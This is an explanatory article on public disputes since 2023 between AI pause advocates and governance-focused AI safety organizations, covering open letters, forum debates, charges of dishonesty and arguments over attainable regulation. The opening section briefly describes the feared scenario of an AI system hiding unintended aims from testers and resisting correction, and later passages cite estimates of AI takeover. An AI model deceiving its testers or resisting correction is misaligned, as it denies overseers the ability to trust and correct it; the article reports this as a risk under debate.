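# Public disputes between AI pause advocates and governance-focused AI safety organizations

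## Who the two sides are and how the dispute began

Since 2023, people who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe have argued in public over how to prevent one. Pause campaigners demand that governments stop companies from training more capable systems. Governance groups work mainly through research, advice and lobbying to secure laws, standards and oversight short of a general halt. Campaigners say many governance groups have grown too close to the AI companies to hold them in check. Governance staff reply that protests and sweeping demands damage the credibility that any AI law depends on.

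Both sides start from much the same fear about advanced AI. Engineers create a system such as OpenAI's GPT-4 by training a very large network on text and feedback until its outputs score well, not by writing rules for its behavior. Nobody can yet tell from examining the finished network how it will act in situations that the training did not cover. Some researchers infer that a system far more capable than people could pursue aims its makers never intended, hide those aims during tests and resist correction. Others worry more about people using such systems to build weapons. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with hundreds of professors, signed a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction.

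People who agree on this can still disagree about the remedy. A researcher who expects dangerous systems within a few years, and doubts that any test would catch a system that deceives its testers, has reason to want all AI development to stop. A colleague with the same fear may think that safety research needs stronger models to study, or that a halt in one country would let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, and may therefore prefer rules that tighten as models improve. They may also disagree about whether voters would accept drastic measures and whether legislators would stop listening to anyone who proposed them.

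Most campaigners now use "pause" to mean a halt to training AI systems more capable than today's, usually by law or treaty, until developers can show that such systems are safe. In a mutual pause, a developer promises to stop if all the other leading developers stop too. A developer that pauses unilaterally stops regardless of what the others do.

### The organizations

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. By mid-2026 the group had an organized presence in more than 15 countries and had run on less than $600,000 in total since its founding. It asks for a binding international treaty, with verification and a standing body to enforce it, and does not ask any country to stop alone. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership. Its founder, Holly Elmore, came from animal advocacy and was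 organizing protests independently in 2023.

Stop AI, an activist group that formed in 2024 in Oakland, California, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, a London group, lobbies legislators. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that otherwise questions the value of opening with extinction risk, a three-person ControlAI team persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

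The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is much older than these groups. Its staff worked on the theory of safe AI for about two decades before its leaders concluded that the research would come too late and began advocating an international halt. Two of those leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It makes grants, lobbies governments and organizes open letters.

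The governance groups include the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, publishes policy research and trains people for policy careers. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, organized the May 2023 extinction statement. It also does technical research, and its political arm sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. Encode, which began as a youth organization called Encode Justice, campaigns for AI legislation. The Horizon fellowship places people with technical knowledge in US congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

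Much of the money for this work has come from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test companies' models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and they need the companies' cooperation for their most in-depth tests. This dependence makes them lab-adjacent researchers, a loose category that also includes safety researchers employed by the companies.

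A few terms recur in the dispute. Capture is the charge that a body meant to check an industry has come to serve it, through money, careers, friendship or shared outlook. Safety-washing means presenting work as a gain in safety when it mainly improves a company's image or products. The radical flank effect is the influence, good or bad, that a movement's radical wing has on support for its moderate wing. Governance staff worry that this effect will hurt them, while campaigners tend to expect it to help. Campaigners hope an ambitious demand will widen the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme, and so make a moderate bill seem mild by comparison.

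### Where the line blurs

The two camps overlap a good deal, and people's private beliefs about a pause don't reliably show which camp they belong to. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him. He was then at Open Philanthropy and spent much of his time helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which are a company's own published rules on the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

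Karnofsky feared that a campaign for a full pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or a ban might cover large training runs but not chip production or work on better algorithms, so that progress would leap ahead once the ban ended. He thought an American law against training runs above the scale of the day's best models would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement yet. He thought a pause by executive order, which the next president would probably overturn, would be bad. He held both views with low confidence. A campaigner could accept most of this reasoning and still object to where he put his effort.

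Pause advocates also support governance work. MIRI employs policy researchers who work out how governments could verify a halt. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the European Union's AI Act to cover general systems such as GPT-4, and in October 2023 it joined Encode Justice in a letter calling for AI licensing in the United States. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 combines a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe with a demand that any governance group could make, mandatory testing of consumer products before release. PauseAI's organizers leave most policy drafting to others and argue that the public following they are building would help any serious safety measure pass.

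In practice, the camps differ in which demand they put first in public and how closely they are willing to work with AI companies. These are differences of strategy, which can divide people bitterly even when they share a goal, because each side can see the other as an obstacle to it.

### The open letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause reached a wide audience about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the halt to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By August 2026 there were 31,810.

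The Future of Life Institute asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Labs and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. Apart from the halt itself, the institute was already proposing a governance programme, which also included new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, certification of AI systems and legal liability for harm.

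Signatories had different reasons for signing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, endorsed the six-month halt outright. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, signed although he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Musk predicted that the leading developers would ignore the appeal, and they did. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the letter did not go far enough, and called for an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and other researchers who study the present harms of AI objected that the institute was drawing attention to speculative futures and away from people AI systems were already hurting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

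### The forum debate of September 2023

Six months later the argument moved into effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them had taken up AI risk early. In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a series of essays for and against a pause, and the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects them. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander (2023) wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, many had signed the March letter, and the organizers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month halt.

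Critics raised practical objections to the pause. Companies would probably need six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could make one big jump when it ended instead of moving in small steps that researchers could study, a problem known as compute overhang. The companies most worried about safety were also the most likely to comply, so they would lose ground to the rest.

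Participants offered several alternatives. An anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for conditional pauses, which would begin only when the danger was close. In Alexander's account, the ideal pause starts just before developers could build dangerous AI and lasts almost as long as the leader's head start. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for slightly less than two years. The weakness is that nobody may know when to start the pause or how long the lead is.

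David Manheim preferred to start with a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which would readily approve small systems and hold back the most advanced ones until it had examined them. Alexander thought such agencies predictably block good things along with bad, but that this might be acceptable if the alternative were extinction. A regulator would not help if a system could fool the examiners or do harm from inside the test environment, so Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a total stop. A stop would be hard to sustain because, as algorithms and hardware improve, people will eventually be able to train powerful systems on ordinary computers, and a ban would have to reach ever further into everyday computing to keep working. Alexander guessed that a stop might delay powerful AI by a few decades.

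Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, opposed all of these. She argued that safety researchers had learned little until they had capable models to experiment on, that a pause would push work to countries and hidden labs less concerned with safety, and that enforcing a ban worldwide would require a dangerous concentration of power. Manheim replied in the comments that she was attacking a straw man, since he wanted national rules and negotiation toward a treaty and had not proposed a sudden stop by a few countries. Belrose answered that she did not expect such a treaty and would oppose it if it came.

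Belrose's estimates explain much of the disagreement. She put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to control AI at 1 to 2 percent, and the chance of tyranny if a global pause worked at roughly 30 to 40 percent. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. Karnofsky, writing the next month, put the chance of a world run by AI with the wrong aims at 10 to 90 percent if developers built it soon and on the current path. Anyone who accepts Belrose's numbers should fear a working pause more than a failure to control AI, while someone near the top of Karnofsky's range should fear the loss of control more. Her tyranny estimate is the weaker of her two because it depends on her assumption that a working pause would very likely need a form of world government. Manheim pointed out that an ordinary treaty with inspections would be much less dangerous.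 He thought most of the disagreements were about predictions rather than values, and hoped that evidence would narrow them.

Elmore raised a different question, about who should do the persuading. She argued that people worried about AI had relied almost entirely on an "inside game" of working with companies and officials, and had neglected protest and public campaigning even though polls showed wide support for slowing down. She also warned that a movement whose members worked inside the industry or took its money risked being captured by it. Her essay has the highest score in the collection on the EA Forum, with 263 points to Belrose's 141. Readers there upvote posts for being well argued as well as for views they share, but the score hardly suggests that they wanted to keep campaigners out. On 29 September 2023 she was at a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco. She later discussed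 it with the video-maker Rob Miles in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which jacobjacob arranged because he could not decide what to think of such protests.

### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month halt.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI, whose first protest takes place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
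- September 2023: The Effective Altruism Forum hosts its debate on a pause.
- October 2023: Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, publishes *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*; two days later Karnofsky defends responsible scaling policies.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
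- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute releases a call to prohibit superintelligence, which over 134,000 people go on to sign.
- Late 2025: Stop AI warns police and OpenAI that a co-founder it has expelled may turn violent, and OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices; no attack follows.
- 2026: PauseAI condemns a violent attack whose suspect, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public Discord server.
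- June 2026: Anthropic states that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development.
- September 2026: The Pro-Human AI Declaration passes one million signatures.

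## The case for demanding a stop openly

Campaigners give two reasons for calling openly for a halt: honesty requires it, and it works better than discretion. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which campaigners might put like this:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that could kill everyone, and nobody knows how to make such systems safe.
2. The right response is to stop building more capable systems until somebody does know.
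3. Many respected people in AI safety believe this but avoid saying it in public, because they want to keep their influence.
4. Their silence makes a stop look like a fringe demand. It misleads officials and voters, and it raises the price of speaking for everyone else.
5. Most officials and voters have never heard the argument, and many take it seriously once somebody explains it plainly.
6. Public demands and moral disapproval can restrain companies, even before any law passes.

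Therefore, people who want a stop should say so publicly and help others to demand it.

### The charge of lying

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) makes the harshest version of the honesty argument. Leahy and Alfour had discussed a pause with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and complained that too many of them reasoned the same way. These people thought halting progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be wonderful but could not happen, so they should argue for something that could. They also thought that voicing extreme beliefs or impossible demands would lose them the audience for achievable ones, so they should choose their words tactically while never stating an outright falsehood.

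Leahy and Alfour count it as lying when people hide their beliefs in a way that will predictably leave others believing something false, whatever their intention and even if they avoid outright falsehoods. Suppose an official asks a researcher about AI policy, and she answers that company safety rules are a sensible middle way. She may mean it, but if she also thinks the companies' work should already have stopped, and the official leaves believing that experts see no need to stop, by this definition she has lied to him. If she did it to protect her standing, Leahy and Alfour call it lying for personal gain.

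Leahy and Alfour said that such tact had become one of the biggest obstacles to their lobbying, because people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. Their newest example of this tact was the responsible scaling policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that promoted such policies, called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour accused ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, of the "loudest silence" and accused companies of using his policies to safety-wash the building of larger models.

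They also thought honesty was the better strategy. They hoped ARC and Open Philanthropy would announce that a sane world would stop all progress toward AGI. Safety staff at the AI companies would then repeat the message, followed by any company leaders who agreed, and together they would all organize against whoever kept racing. Each speaker would lose some influence at first, though presumably less as others joined in.

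### What the accused replied

Christiano replied in the comments on the forum LessWrong. He denied ever having hidden his views and linked to a short post he had written the week before on scaling policies, regulation and pauses. He wrote that he often said the world would face less risk if developers could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that such coordination looked costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

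ControlAI had unintentionally supplied some evidence in Christiano's favor. That month it was sending a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent and the overall chance of doom at 50 percent. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, saw the video as an attack on him. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it mainly used Christiano as a credible source. Leahy and Alfour had accused Christiano of silence about stopping, not about the size of the risk, but someone who publicly puts the chance of doom at 50 percent is not obviously guarding his respectability. Neyman also complained that ControlAI was campaigning anonymously, and asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection to it. At the time, ControlAI's website listed its director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture.

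Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who disclosed that he was friendly with many of those under attack, disputed Leahy and Alfour's account of what moderates believe. He doubted that pausing only large training runs would achieve much, because of compute overhang, and thought an adequate halt would mean asking chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC to mostly shut down. He attributed much of the moderates' reticence to the technical difficulty of working out which kind of pause would be better than well-designed scaling policies. If he ran the United States, he would slow scaling considerably but, without strong international coordination, would focus on safety standards similar to those policies. He thought such standards, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5 percent, partly by forcing a stop when one became necessary. Moderates who share this view are therefore not concealing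 a wish to stop now.

Daniel Filan remarked that nobody can get international coordination without trying to communicate what they want. Joe Collman doubted that a scaling policy would ever trigger a stop, since a company could always argue that pausing alone does no good. He also complained that ARC's wording dismissed a pause without an argument. Greenblatt conceded that ARC should have said its conclusion was not obvious. He agreed with Leahy and Alfour that people and organizations should state clearly how dangerous they think AI is and what governments would ideally do. He also found it "sketchy" to withhold true statements to stay respectable and gain power.

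A reader of Leahy and Alfour on the EA Forum compared the dispute to one over the minimum wage. A person may want $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because legislators might pass it. This is not dishonest unless the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20. The comparison is a good defense of Greenblatt, who had said what he would prefer, but a weaker one of a campaigner who never mentions $20 and lets everyone conclude that no expert wants more than $15.

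### Uninformed politicians

Alfour returned to the subject in February 2026, by which time he had devised ControlAI's program of briefing legislators. He wrote that policy groups misunderstood their audience. He divides political work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest part, because politicians care about staying alive as much as anyone does, but he argued that policy groups treat it as the hard part and so guard their respectability and avoid subjects that sound extreme. Most of the politicians his colleagues meet have never heard of superintelligence or the warnings about extinction. On this view, a group that leaves extinction out of its briefings to protect its standing is withholding what its audience most needs to know. He took ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians as proof that experts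 were wrong to call the subject too extreme for politicians.

Alfour used the name "the Spectre" for the AI safety community's habit of producing respectable alternatives to telling people about the risk of extinction. An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic. An engineer can join a company's safety team or a third-party evaluator, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to officials. A donor can fund any of them. Each choice has a plausible defense, and Alfour did not blame any one person or group. He thought politicians and the public heard about the danger ten years too late as a result of this pattern.

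Someone who briefs officials in Europe described a similar situation that spring. He said perhaps 2 percent of the policymakers he dealt with knew enough to have an opinion. Another 10 percent had heard something about the danger, mostly from people who dismissed it, and the rest had never discussed it. These are one man's impressions of his own contacts, but they match Alfour's impressions of where the shortage is.

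Information may not be enough. One commenter told Alfour that a politician might sign a vague statement after a single briefing, but that legislators must accept the worldview behind a law that prevents companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour replied that he aimed to build a series of public commitments, each harder and more important than the last. Habryka questioned Alfour's own candor, charging that ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes had exaggerated their harm, probably to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

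### Soares on courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) told people in AI policy that they were being too cowardly. He argued that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so anyone who mentions extinction as if it were a shameful belief teaches the audience to treat it as one. By courage he meant stating the real worry, which a speaker can do politely. By that standard, someone who fears superintelligence but talks only about terrorists making bioweapons lacks courage, as does someone who thinks the danger is large but says that even a tiny chance deserves attention.

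Soares's evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before its publication. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction did not reply, and most people working in AI declined to comment. Members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it in public. The endorsements show that some well-placed people will publicly back a blunt warning, although praising a book does not commit them to supporting a ban. The private praise from Congress fits both Soares's view that politicians are ready to listen and the moderates' view that speaking openly about extinction still hurts a politician.

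Soares had advised friends drafting SB 1047, the California bill, to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand regulation with real force. After the veto, one of them concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and he thought politicians had little reason to see it differently when the bill mostly called for annual safety reports. Such a modest request would look suspicious, he thought, if its supporters believed everyone might die. He admitted that the veto didn't show which explanation was right. His friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people in Washington would accept, but remained unsure whether a bolder bill would have done better.

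One commenter accepted the advice about confidence but noted that it works for milder positions too. A person can say without embarrassment that the risk is real and society should do more about it, while rejecting the claim that everyone will die. Another warned that listeners feel insulted when a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their audience already believes.

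### Elmore's case for public pressure

In her 2023 forum essay, Elmore also argued that politicians can resist an industry lobby when they know voters support them, and that public support gives groups working inside the system more bargaining strength. ARC, for instance, would worry less about losing access to companies' models if the companies needed its approval to reassure the public. She cited an example from animal advocacy, where the Good Food Institute welcomed the meat producer Tyson Foods' investment in a clean-meat startup while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson.

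She chose "pause" as the demand because it is short and hard to distort. A call to regulate AI could mean almost anything, including rules that suit the companies. A pause would also shift the burden of proof from the public to the developers. Like other campaigners, she hoped the demand would widen the Overton window. American polls taken in the week after the March 2023 open letter found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause on AI research, while a replication by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 percent.

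Elmore conceded that historians struggle to prove that advocacy caused any particular reform. Her examples of success include the campaigns for women's suffrage and for Prohibition. Prohibition shows that a movement can win a national ban on a profitable product, although the United States repealed that ban after thirteen years. She worried most about partisanship, because if Donald Trump took up the slogan, his opponents might turn against it overnight. She expected AI to become a partisan issue anyway and hoped that a broad coalition would soften the effect.

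Some supporters of public pressure would begin with people's existing concerns rather than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends this when the aim is to get people to vote or write letters. The essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, in which accounts of existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This answers the old complaint that extinction talk distracts people from harms AI is already causing, but worry alone may not lead them to act.

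### Stigma as a faster remedy

Some campaigners want building advanced AI to become a disreputable job. Holly Elmore discussed using large protests to create stigma in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview on The Inside View podcast. The appeal of this approach is its speed. Legislators have to pass a bill over industry opposition before a regulator can enforce it, and a treaty usually takes longer. An engineer can refuse a job this week if her friends would be ashamed of her for taking it, and refusals would hurt a company that competes for scarce researchers without any politician having to agree. One participant in a discussion on *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, her page of brief EA Forum posts, argued that companies already benefit from the same social force because they have made it "cool" to race and uncool to say that racing may well kill everyone.

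Elmore applies the argument to individuals. When Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she called him a sellout. In a long published account of his reasons, he had acknowledged a significant probability that technology built by such companies would destroy humanity's future. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Shapira, she accused other respected figures of selling out, including Yudkowsky and Shapira himself. Shapira objected to her speculation about people's motives but credited her with raising uncomfortable truths.

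Her best historical parallel is drunk driving. She credits Mothers Against Drunk Driving with both the stigma against it and the legal drinking age of 21. Because the group sought both, the case cannot show that stigma works faster than law or without it. Stigma also most affects people who care what safety campaigners think. If they are the only ones who refuse to work at AI companies, the companies will fill those jobs with people who worry less.

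### The Bensinger–Alexander exchange

In spring 2026 Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, revived the charge of dishonesty in a post on X. He wrote that effective altruists tended to choose their words for effect and to plead modesty when they wanted to dismiss a view they disliked. He accused Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of a double standard. He said they assumed that developers could make AI safe unless somebody proved otherwise, but that governments could not cooperate unless somebody proved they could. He also said they played down their fears to save up influence for later.

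Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. He pointed out that Karnofsky had spoken publicly in favor of a pause, and that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent and had wished for five to ten more years before AGI. Neither man said that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, because neither believed it. Alexander wanted the movement to try many desperate strategies at once, and he accused MIRI and a few PauseAI people of sabotaging all of them except their own. He also blamed MIRI's early talk of superintelligence for drawing Altman and Musk into AI.

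Bensinger answered that a few frank remarks were not enough. He wanted to judge Anthropic by its average public statement, giving most weight to the statements it promoted most. Amodei had given his 25 percent figure because an interviewer asked him on stage, and few people outside the field would realize what "really, really badly" meant. Amodei had told lawmakers that long-term risks were abstract and distant. Bensinger denied that MIRI had sped up AI development much, and asked how his criticism could sabotage anybody's research.

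Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, thought Bensinger and Alexander were both wrong about who believed what. He thought parts of Bensinger's description fitted Anthropic's leaders but not the researchers who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, who generally considered an AI takeover more likely than Amodei did and had been reasonably honest about it. Bensinger apologized for lumping these groups together and for seeming to condemn Open Philanthropy's staff in general, but he stood by his criticism of Anthropic and of a wider culture of soft-pedaling. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

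Alexander had asked whether these leaders ever disclosed their fears, while Bensinger had asked whether an ordinary listener would learn of them. A company can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Bensinger's standard is fairest for a company that promotes its products far more loudly than its warnings. It is harder to apply to a policy researcher, because someone must first decide which of her beliefs she should emphasize most. If she thinks regulation is more likely than a pause campaign to prevent catastrophe, she will talk mostly about regulation without hiding anything.

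### Which premises survive

The claim that most officials are uninformed withstands criticism best, since the critics mainly doubt that informing them will be enough. The claim that many moderates conceal their beliefs is defensible only in a weaker form, because Christiano and Greenblatt gave reasons for preferring other policies, and campaigners have sometimes misjudged what their opponents think. Bensinger published another conversation in which Shlegeris told him that he had misread a reviewer who called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important".

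Some people do censor themselves, though. The LessWrong editor who featured Soares's post admitted they had been more cautious than they now wished. A technical researcher reported on *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that the policy professionals he met were afraid to mention extinction risk or a pause. Shlegeris also accepted that some effective altruists equivocate. If people like these privately want a stop, their silence makes it look like a fringe demand.

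The honesty argument cannot establish that a stop is the right policy. People who accept the danger still disagree about that for reasons unrelated to candor. The hope that public demands and stigma will restrain companies rests on encouraging polls and on historical parallels that each side can interpret in its own favor. These arguments support a narrower conclusion than the campaigners', which is that people who want a stop should say so openly to officials and voters, even if they work on a less ambitious bill. Greenblatt largely accepted this conclusion.

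## The case for attainable rules and a guarded public image

A person can tell every official who asks that she would like AI development to stop, and still think that a campaign for a stop does harm. Critics of pause activism worry mainly about what legislators will do once a campaign has their attention. Several writers supply the parts of their argument:

1. Governments will decide whether AI companies have to work safely, and officials take advice from people they trust.
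2. An adviser loses that trust by making demands that look extreme or by using arguments that collapse when somebody checks them. Her allies can lose it for her in the same way.
3. Legislators will not pass a general halt soon, whoever asks for it.
4. They may pass narrower rules on reporting, outside audits and whistleblowers, which would reduce some of the danger now and show governments where they need stricter ones.
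5. If public pressure did produce a halt, it would probably be a badly designed one that left the world in more danger.

Therefore, people who fear a catastrophe should work for rules that can pass, and should keep their distance from campaigns for a stop.

Two of the critics work in policy. Anton Leicht says in *Press Play To Continue* that he spends much of his time on international AI policy. He wrote the essay in 2026, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. Nat Purser, who works on AI at the policy group Public Knowledge, criticized the same plan in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* and said the views were her own. Most of the other critics here wrote in a personal capacity on the EA Forum or LessWrong.

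Leicht proposes a program for the fourth premise. Governments would first require transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protection, and would hire people able to use the information. They would then build a closely supervised market of independent assessors, and only after that decide which further laws the remaining dangers required. He thinks nobody knows enough about future AI to justify a drastic remedy. He also thinks the present situation is lucky, because several private companies share the lead and democracies control most of the supply chain, and that somebody worse might lead the next attempt after a stop.

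Critics often mix objections to a pause with objections to the groups campaigning for it and their methods. Eevee (2024) asked the EA Forum, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, and Marcus Abramovitch's answer included all three. He doubted that a pause was good policy, thought it very unlikely to happen and called PauseAI's stunts juvenile. Yanni Kyriacos replied that an argument against a pause is not an argument against the organization, and that donors should consider the two separately.

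Some objections to a pause would remain even if its advocates behaved better at protests. Matthew Barnett told Eevee that AI would bring large benefits and that people would die because of a delay. He would oppose a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but might campaign for one that cut it by 10 points. Søren Elverlin answered that he expected a reduction of about 10 points.

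### Good policy, bad politics

In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) suggested that pause campaigners learn from people who oppose new housing. He pointed out that the most effective such group in Britain is called the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. Opponents of a development usually say they want homes that are affordable and don't harm wildlife. If nobody can build on those terms, they can blame the developer. Clare thought pause campaigners should likewise ask governments to make companies prove that their models are safe. Companies would have to pass independent audits, publish risk analyses and compensate people who lost work to automation.

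In a post on 23 October 2023, Clare recommended rules that "ostensibly" aimed at safety, and observed that companies would struggle to meet them. After feedback, he revised the post the next day, dropping "ostensibly" and adding that the proposal was not about pausing AI, since worried people want safe progress rather than an end to progress.

The first version is open to the complaint that Leahy and Alfour made about moderates that same month, because the campaigner asks for audits while hoping for a halt. The second avoids that complaint if the campaigner really would let a company proceed once it met the requirements. One commenter thought the distinction made little difference in practice, because a rule that demands proof of safety amounts to a pause if nobody can yet prove that an advanced system is safe.

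Other readers doubted that housing was a good guide. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had attacked those technologies by name. Builders have less power than AI companies, and no government fears losing a race to build houses. One reader said Extinction Rebellion's demand for net-zero British emissions by 2025 had made a 2050 target seem mainstream.

Polling supports Clare, though less strongly than the housing comparison suggests. Rethink Priorities found that 51 percent supported a pause and 70 percent wanted an AI regulator similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Opposition was about the same, with 25 percent against the pause and 21 percent against the regulator. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What happens after we stop AI* attributed the pause's weaker appeal to the lack of anything for voters to look forward to, and compared "Stop AI" to Democrats' warnings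 about threats to democracy.

Polls are a poor guide to how a senator will treat a lobbyist who has asked for a pause. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant feared that a group whose request for a pause was refused could not then ask for anything else. Another expected opponents to quote any support for a pause as proof that a group wanted to throw away America's technological lead, but conceded that opponents had also made misleading attacks on SB 1047. A third thought it would do little harm to call a pause the best policy while admitting that it could not pass yet. This participant also thought that people who dismissed the idea even in theory were narrowing the Overton window.

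SB 1047 is the campaigners' best evidence on this charge. It mainly required safety plans, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but leading AI companies fought it and Newsom vetoed it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an EA Forum essay from 2026, likens the safety community's moderation to Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Hitler. The veto shows that a modest bill can meet fierce opposition. As Soares conceded, it does not show whether a bolder bill would have done better. Leicht, writing two years later, thought work on reporting rules and whistleblower protection was going "pretty well".

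Abramovitch preferred such rules for a different reason. He argued that almost any regulation slows developers down, but a register of powerful chips or a security standard also does something useful beyond that, while a pause alone does not. Greg Colbourn replied that none of these rules matters unless a company has to pause when its model crosses a red line. Most governance groups would struggle to reject this, because a company has little reason to fear failing an audit that can never stop anything.

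Leicht also argues that the pause has attracted the wrong allies in Congress. Sanders belongs to the populist left, and Josh Hawley, who expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the bill, belongs to the populist right. Ideas they have shared before, such as a cap on credit-card interest, have not become law, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Within hours of the bill's introduction, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it with terms like "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expects other moderates to condemn the moratorium too, as an easy way to show that their own AI proposals are not hostile to growth.

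Campaigners could welcome that last prediction, because a senator who attacks the moratorium to make her own AI bill look reasonable is using it much as they hope moderates will. Leicht denies that they benefit, because he sees no moderates who share their purpose. A senator borrowing from Sanders would take the popular worry about jobs and leave out extinction. Leicht's objection is therefore strongest for people who care only about extinction, and weaker for anyone who would welcome mandatory testing whatever a senator's stated reason.

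### The look of activism

In December 2024 a LessWrong writer who shared PauseAI's goal urged people not to associate AI safety with activism. The writer had met some of PauseAI's members and thought them good and thoughtful. But the public increasingly sees activists as "defect-bots", a game theory term for players who never cooperate. Activists have attacked works of art, blocked roads and lied about their opponents, and a few have celebrated killings. The writer stressed that PauseAI does none of this. But its slogans, its protests outside company offices and the pause symbols in its supporters' online names will lead people to connect it with groups that do these things.

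The writer offered no evidence about how the public sees PauseAI, and one reader called the post too shallow to change anybody's mind. The charge is also hard to answer, because PauseAI cannot remove a resemblance by behaving well. The charge has become easier to make since the violent attack of 2026, which PauseAI condemned.

Some critics have remembered protests as worse than they were. Abramovitch told Eevee that PauseAI's protesters called Altman and Amodei evil. When asked for evidence, he linked to a video of them chanting that OpenAI and Anthropic "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were reckless. He accepted he might have misremembered but maintained he was "directionally correct". West, who had hosted the forum's pause debate, thought "reckless" was fairly tame for a protest.

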